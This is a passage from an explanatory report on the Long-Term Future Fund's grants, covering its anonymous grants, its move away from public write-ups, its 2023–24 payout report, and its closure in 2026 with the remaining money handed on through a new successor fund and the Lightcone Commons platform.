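Gleave gave reasons for caution about such grants in May 2021, when he recommended $250,000 for another doctoral student, Amon Elders. Strong candidates can usually find money elsewhere, so a fund like this one tends to attract people whom other funders have rejected. He also suspected that most of the fund's PhD grants had only let students start their degrees earlier. The first concern hardly applies to Ngo, who had missed a deadline, but the second does. If a university would have funded him from the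 following year, the fund was offering up to $150,000 mainly to save him one year, although he had agreed to return some of the money if other funders came through.

The smallest of the three grants had the least obvious connection to AI. Mrinank Sharma, a first-year doctoral student at Oxford, received $9,798 for living expenses while he helped a team at Imperial College London estimate the effects of lifting and then reimposing COVID-19 restrictions. Bergal thought the research was unlikely to have much effect on the long-term future. But Sharma ran Oxford's AI safety group, and Bergal had the impression that COVID research was an unusually good way to build a reputation in machine learning. She was generally wary of paying for work that funders with nearer-term aims might support, but this opportunity was brief and she knew of no such funder who could act in time.

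A grant's stated purpose can therefore understate how much the fund cared about AI. For the same reason, the fund could only judge the success of Sharma's grant years later, by whether he had gone on to work on AI safety.

### The anonymous student

The last of the AI grants, of up to $40,000, went to a doctoral student in technical AI safety whose university paid too little. The student could not afford a new laptop, and Gleave thought that money worries were also raising the risk of burnout. The student had a "strong personal preference" against being identified in a public report. The managers made this the fund's first anonymised grant, partly to let other applicants know that anonymity was possible.

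The managers acknowledged that anonymity makes it harder for donors to hold them to account, and they took some precautions. All of them supported the grant, and none had a conflict of interest. They also asked Rohin Shah, a well-known safety researcher not affiliated with the fund, to review it. Shah found it clearly above the funding bar. His main concern was that the student might not work on safety after graduating, which he considered a fairly minor risk. The managers asked readers whether they should make anonymous grants at all, and what other safeguards they should add.

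Shah's review showed donors that a named person outside the fund had seen the application and approved of it. But Shah had ties to the managers. He had worked at CHAI, where Gleave was studying, and he wrote a newsletter on AI alignment to which Bergal contributed. In a field this small, a reviewer who knows the subject will often know the managers too, so such a review is a reasonable check on the quality of a grant but a weaker check on favouritism.

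By May 2021 the fund had a new team, chaired by Bergal, and it reported 27 grants worth $1,650,795, more than it had spent in all of 2020. Two recipients were unnamed. One received $33,000 for research on how AI systems can learn from human preferences. Hubinger was only moderately excited about the project, but the grantee would be working closely with an established safety organisation. Hubinger wrote that Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI had looked at the grant and thought it "pretty solid". He also wrote that the managers would grant anonymity only to applicants with sufficiently compelling reasons.

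The other unnamed grant renewed support for a doctoral student, with $41,869 over two years for things like office equipment and a cleaning service. The managers mentioned no outside review of this grant. Gleave used it to make the general case for topping up students' pay. He estimated that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. He would gladly pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time and would lean against paying $200. He saw about a 25% chance that this student would not move to directly relevant work within three years, in which case he would regret the grant.

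Donors learn more from this than from most of the write-ups on named grantees. The fund published an amount, a purpose and a manager's doubts for both unnamed grants, which shows it could withhold a name and still explain its reasoning.

### Public reports become optional

On 13 November 2021, Bergal and Vollmer made public reports optional for everyone who applied to EA Funds. Individuals and new organisations could decline with very little effect on their chances, while an established organisation might reduce its chances slightly. Applicants no longer had to give a reason for staying anonymous, though six months earlier they had needed a compelling one. Bergal and Vollmer did not mention outside reviewers in the announcement.

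Bergal wanted the LTFF to become a default source of money for individuals and new organisations, and some of them were staying away because they feared publicity. She thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency. As a compromise, a commenter proposed that the fund publish the kind of grant and the total spent on it, such as $100,000 for mental health support in a quarter, without naming anyone. Bergal liked the idea and said she would discuss it. But she wanted grantees to be able to opt out of being listed even under very broad categories, and thought earlier anonymous reports had been more detailed than people would like.

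Objections grew after the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. One critic on the EA Funds thread called the fund a "black box" that could be paying the managers' friends for all anyone knew. Another accepted that managers need not publish their full reasoning but insisted that they account for money they hold on trust. A third had pointed out that Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate, recommended these funds to "most people", who had no way of judging whether the managers deserved their trust.

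EA Funds replied that the vast majority of projects did not opt out and that its trustees oversaw large grants. One manager, hurt by a comparison with con artists, said that the fund already published more than most institutions and that detecting fraud was a job for auditors. Auditors and trustees can catch theft, but they don't tell donors whether the grants were good. The parent charity's annual accounts did not help donors either, because they listed organisations that received more than £25,000 but not individuals, who were the most likely to want privacy.

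Donors also got unclear answers about whose money paid for the unreported grants. In April 2022 Caleb Parikh, the interim head of EA Funds, said that EA Funds referred private grants to private funders, so donors were not paying for projects they could not see. But under the policy, the fund offered these referrals only when managers were uncomfortable using its own money, and Bergal later confirmed that the fund no longer publicly reported some of the grants it made.

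There is a strong case for letting people withhold their names, particularly when they are asking for help with their health, but a much weaker one for leaving a grant out of the record altogether. The fund could have kept publishing amounts and broad purposes, as it did for the student in November 2020, and asked an outsider to review the larger grants. For the few people who might still have been recognisable from a description, the managers could have combined several grants into one total.

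Bergal also stopped requiring detailed write-ups of the grants that remained public, because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. A public database of recipients, amounts and short project descriptions replaced the write-ups. She had hoped managers would keep publishing their reasons voluntarily, but in 2023 she admitted that this was never going to happen unless she actively encouraged it. She still thought the tradeoff was good, because she had always cared more about making good grants than about adding to public knowledge.

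## The 2023–24 report and the closure of 2026

Applications kept rising after Bergal stopped requiring write-ups. The fund received about 35 a month in late 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Between January 2022 and April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. It accepted 37.4% of all applications, or half of those the managers did not reject at first glance.

The fund's managers raised the funding bar at the end of 2022 because less money was available for longtermist projects generally. Bergal calculated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. On 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870 left and was spending about $1 million a month.

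The managers were also trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. To ease the change, the foundation agreed to add two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million. Bergal hoped to raise at least $10 million for the coming year, so the full match would have covered only about a third of her goal. The managers' aim was reasonable, but other money was hard to find at the time.

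### Applications on hold

While they waited for donations, the managers put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had met the fund's standard for funding. One commenter on the EA Forum had just spoken to an applicant who knew nothing about the hold, and asked whether the managers had told the people affected. Another commenter had applied at the end of April and had written twice over four months without a reply. A manager apologised, saying that the team had missed the emails and that an explanation should have just arrived in the applicant's inbox.

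That answered one person's complaint but did not explain why applicants had to learn of the freeze from a public post. The fund's median response time of 29 days was no defence, since it covered the period before the freeze and a median does not show the slowest cases. Long silences are especially hard on individuals deciding whether to take another job. EA Funds itself later warned that applicants who cannot get an answer in time may choose safer and less useful work.

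Readers also asked how the managers decided which grants were worth the money. One manager guessed that colleagues made explicit numerical estimates for only 5 to 20% of grants. Another usually compared an application with an imagined grant that was only just worth making. If the proposed grant cost three times as much, the manager considered whether three of those borderline grants would do more good.

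Lower pay was another way to stretch the budget. The fund often offered new grantees about 70% of what they might earn in industry, and a commenter asked why it did not match academic pay, since many of them did academic research. One reply was that professors are also rewarded with prestige and job security, which the fund could not offer. That is a fair answer for senior researchers, but many grantees were students or recent graduates.

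The bar rose several more times and peaked around September 2023. By the time Zhang and colleagues published the next payout report, new donations had let the managers lower it to roughly its level in early 2023.

### Where the money went

That report covers May 2023 to March 2024. Linchuan Zhang, its main author, described seven grants at some length, including the contested one to Alignment Ecosystem Development, and listed the rest in a table with a short statement of each one's purpose. The seven account for about 7% of the money listed, and Zhang warned that they were probably not typical.

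The fund published no reasons for any of the five largest grants. John Wentworth received $200,000 for another year of work on abstraction, and donors got a single sentence about his plans. When Wentworth received $35,000 in 2021, Hubinger had written a proper rationale for the grant. Applicants usually wrote the descriptions, which therefore cover what a grantee hoped to do but not why a manager believed it would work.

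In 2023 a reader asked how the fund divided its money among causes, and a manager had no good figures to give. The table below sorts the grants by stated purpose. It includes 11 grants, totaling about $502,000, that Zhang and colleagues list with April 2024 dates.

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 82 | $3,251,785 | 66% |
| AI field-building | 10 | $811,495 | 16% |
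| AI governance and strategy | 12 | $303,015 | 6% |
| Rationality and community | 5 | $249,000 | 5% |
| Biosecurity | 8 | $165,962 | 3% |
| Other or unclear | 11 | $168,235 | 3% |

AI work received 88% of the money, up from 72% in November 2020. This increase is easier to trust than the earlier one because it does not depend on one or two large grants. The fund left 13 further grants out of the report, but even if none of them funded AI work, the share would still be about 80%.

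At least 16 of the grants supported people taking part in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, or continuing work they had begun there. The managers gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford after judging him more self-motivated than the typical MATS graduate. Some of them doubted his proposed research and the value of funding master's degrees at all. He finished early and did not need the whole sum.

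Governance grants remained a small part of the total. The largest was $98,000 for Palisade Research, a new organisation led by Jeffrey Ladish, who planned to show American policymakers what attackers could do with AI systems. In 2019 the fund had turned down Ladish's application to study the rebuilding of civilisation. Habryka had been unenthusiastic about approaching policymakers that year, so the grant suggests that the fund had become more willing to support such work.

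### Judging the results

The write-ups of the highlighted grants describe what happened afterwards, which the earlier reports rarely did. The clearest result, which also cost the least, came from a $1,500 grant to Joshua Clymer for computing time to test whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. They often did not, even when they probably had the knowledge they needed.

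Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, was harder to assess. He received $121,575 for a year, of which $71,000 was his own pay and most of the rest went to contractors. The fund had been his first significant backer. Zhang praised the accuracy of his videos, which typically drew 100,000 to 200,000 views, and noted that Miles had asked for much less than he could earn elsewhere.

But Miles had released no videos for about a year until he published a long one shortly before the report. The grant also paid for podcasts, an online community, a large collection of answers to common questions, and advice to researchers on explaining their work. Zhang thought these projects were less valuable than the videos. The manager who investigated the application agreed that the videos had achieved more but still rated the other projects well above the fund's borderline grants.

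The case for renewing the grant thus rested mainly on old videos, though much of Miles's recent work was of a different kind. View counts show that he reached people, and Zhang had heard that researchers liked how he presented their ideas. Neither shows how many viewers went on to work on AI safety, which would have been a better measure of a field-building grant.

The fund had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. The highlighted grant was for language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but Smith and colleagues instead became known for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings.

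A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a network is hard to understand by looking at its neurons one at a time. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Many of these features are easier to interpret than the neurons. The fund also supported Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the team's paper.

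The AI company Anthropic published very similar research around the same time. Zhang counted both groups' work among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, and believed that Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. A senior figure in technical AI safety who read a draft objected strongly, arguing that Anthropic had produced enough evidence to show the method was worth extending, while the independent team had not settled whether it was. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to judge.

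The objection weakens the claim that the grant changed the field, because Anthropic's paper would probably have drawn other researchers to the method anyway. It is a weaker objection to funding Smith as a promising researcher. If former grantees did go on to do this work at Anthropic, the fund helped train them, whichever paper mattered more.

### A risk of helping AI along

Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received $40,000 to turn blog posts about activation addition into academic papers with the help of outside writers. Activation addition changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher measures the difference in the model's internal activity between two contrasting prompts, such as a loving one and a hateful one, then adds that difference to the model's activity while it answers another prompt. This tends to shift the answer in the chosen direction.

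The managers thought that the research was good and that academic criticism would make the field more rigorous. They also hoped that publication would interest mainstream machine learning researchers in alignment, and that using outside writers would save senior safety researchers time. By the time of the payout report, the team had released two preprints, but as far as Zhang knew, no journal or conference had published either.

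Zhang mainly worried that better control over models could make them more profitable and so speed up the development of more capable AI. The same worry applies to other alignment methods that companies find useful, including training models on human feedback. Zhang guessed that the managers had made the right decision but wrote that they often struggled with such cases.

The grant offered a wider audience for research that was already public, and both the hoped-for benefit and the possible harm depended on that audience. Machine learning researchers who learned the technique might use it to make models safer, more useful, or both. Donors had asked the managers for assurances that the fund would not pay for work that made things worse. Several managers replied that they could not give strong assurances because the consequences of such speculative work were too hard to predict.

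About 30 grants, worth some $1.56 million, were wholly or partly for some kind of interpretability research. They made up nearly a third of the money in the table. The managers then raised their bar for mechanistic interpretability. Advances in the field, some by the fund's own grantees, had attracted other funders and employers, so an extra dollar from the fund was likely to matter less. The managers also wanted to encourage people to try other approaches. Zhang described the change as mild to moderate and said the managers were still broadly optimistic about the research.

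This is a sensible way for a small fund to use its money, provided its managers notice when a subject is becoming crowded. It also means that a higher bar for one kind of research is not evidence that the managers had lost faith in it.

### Missing names and missing grants

According to Zhang and colleagues, 25 grantees, who received $790,251 in total, asked the fund to leave out their names, and another 13, who received $529,819 in total, asked it not to report their grants at all. However, the 25 unnamed grants in the list add up to $1,008,613. One of them, for $127,000, dates from April 2024, but excluding it accounts for only part of the difference.

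Zhang put anonymous grants at about 10% of the total. On the figures in the report, about 20% of the listed grants had no name attached, and 27% of all grants were either unnamed or missing. Most of the unnamed grants were for $30,000 or less, but three of them account for half the money:

- $275,000 for a platform for interpretability research
- $127,000 for policy and technical work on biosecurity
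- $115,000 for a master's degree in computer science

Readers of the previous payout report had suggested that the fund allow privacy freely for small grants and junior researchers but be stricter for large grants. That advice applied most clearly to these three grants, and the fund published no reasons for any of them.

The fund did publish reasons for an unnamed $17,000 grant to study the security risks of new biotechnology, which Zhang had investigated. An academic and an outside biosecurity researcher both supported the plan and the applicant. Zhang had to rely on them more than was comfortable, and thought the grant might have been the fund's best in biosecurity that year, or at least in the top three. This is modest praise, since six of the eight biosecurity grants in the report were for less than $6,000.

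Zhang admitted, when writing about this grant, to having turned slightly against anonymity for grantees. The fund had meant it for people with sensitive personal reasons, or occasionally research that would be dangerous to publicise. Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for it because having a public funder was a nuisance, which was understandable in each case but left everyone else less informed. Another manager disagreed. In the 2023 discussion, one manager had said that most people who asked for privacy were already close to the effective altruism community but did not want the connection widely known.

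The managers had considered letting donors restrict their gifts to public grants. One commenter saw no point, because the fund could use unrestricted gifts for the private grants and carry on as before. A manager replied that if private grants took 10% of the money and donors restricted 80% of it to public grants, the private grants would use up half of the unrestricted money, and the other donors might not like that. The commenter was right that in this example restrictions would not change which grants the fund made until they covered more than 90% of donations, but they could put off donors well before then, as the manager said.

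### Why the managers closed the fund

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund by August 2026, explained why he was stepping down and closing it. When the fund began, few others made grants in AI safety. Since then, larger programmes had started to pay for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building, and new donors were considering how to give away billions of dollars made at AI companies.

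Parikh did not think that reading applications for longer would solve the main problem with spending so much money. He thought the field most needed people who could spot important ideas that others had overlooked and act on them quickly. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do that because they spent little time building organisations or doing research. He and his colleagues also had other work they considered more valuable.

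His last reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which again housed the fund. Many of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward because they went to individuals or companies or supported work close to politics. Others might have harmed CEA's reputation. These grants took up a disproportionate amount of time, and he had started to limit what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it. The tension dated back to at least 2019, when CEA twice refused Lauren Lee's grant.

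The arrival of other funders is the weakest of these reasons, because EA Funds opened a replacement on the same day. The Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, will make many of the same kinds of grants, usually below $150,000. EA Funds argued that large institutions rarely provide the first $25,000 that a new organisation may need, and that the field needs many more organisations before it can use the money now on its way. It also hired a full-time team, the opposite of the model Parikh preferred. What the managers wanted to do with their time therefore explains the closure better than any lack of need for small grants.

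Parikh did not want to pass on the old name because he thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people. The fund had kept its name in 2018, when a committee replaced Beckstead, but by 2026 it had a reputation that a new team could have benefited from without earning it.

Giving What We Can drew the same distinction. After evaluating the Long-Term Future Fund, it had relied on the managers' judgement since 2023 to allocate part of its own fund for reducing catastrophic risks. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explained that Giving What We Can's researchers could not apply the old evaluation to a fund with a new team and scope. The researchers assess whether a fund is among the most cost-effective places to give within its cause. A favourable evaluation helped donors who could not judge the grants themselves, but it supported the fund as a whole and not each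 grant.

### The last $3.7 million

The managers decided to give about $0.9 million, a quarter of the remaining balance, to the Transformative AI Fund. They kept control of the other $2.8 million or so for existing applications and longtermist projects. Parikh argued that this would respect donors' wishes, help a successor get started, and avoid lowering the standard for grants to spend the money before closing. The new fund will not support work on biosecurity or nuclear weapons unless that work also involves AI. This scope is narrower than the one donors to the old fund had agreed to support, though the old fund had given little to either area.

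Much of the larger share was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka had just started. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides whose rankings to follow and how closely. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving away in that round. For a $100,000 project, a funder giving away $3 million would pay $75,000 and one giving away $1 million would pay $25,000. Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round, so the Long-Term Future Fund could have supplied up to a seventh of it.

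Habryka was therefore partly responsible for the money and also ran the platform that would help distribute it. Lightcone agreed to waive its usual fees of 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, which would have come to as much as $140,000. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the more serious conflict was in who received the grants, because in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was unavoidable and acceptable as long as everyone acknowledged it.

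The objection is sound, and the waiver does not answer it. Lightcone also still has its own interest, because a larger first round makes a new platform more attractive to other funders. In 2020 the managers disclosed their ties beside each grant and stayed out of votes on their own organisations. Parikh promised nothing similar for the final grants, although the same precautions would have taken little effort.

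The first round was over by mid-November 2026, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* linked to a report on the round's results. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lets funders choose whether to publish their individual grants, and evaluators can decide whether to reveal their rankings. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers can therefore publish a full account of how they spent their donors' last $2.8 million, but the platform does not require it.

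EA Funds plans fuller reporting for the Transformative AI Fund, with quarterly reports that give totals by cause and grant size, assess results, and explain a representative selection of grants. Private grants will stay out of the fund's public database but count towards the totals, which would fill one of the gaps in the 2023–24 report. EA Funds promised the first report by the end of 2026. It has also agreed to an evaluation by Giving What We Can, which expects to begin in early 2027, once the fund has made enough grants to judge.
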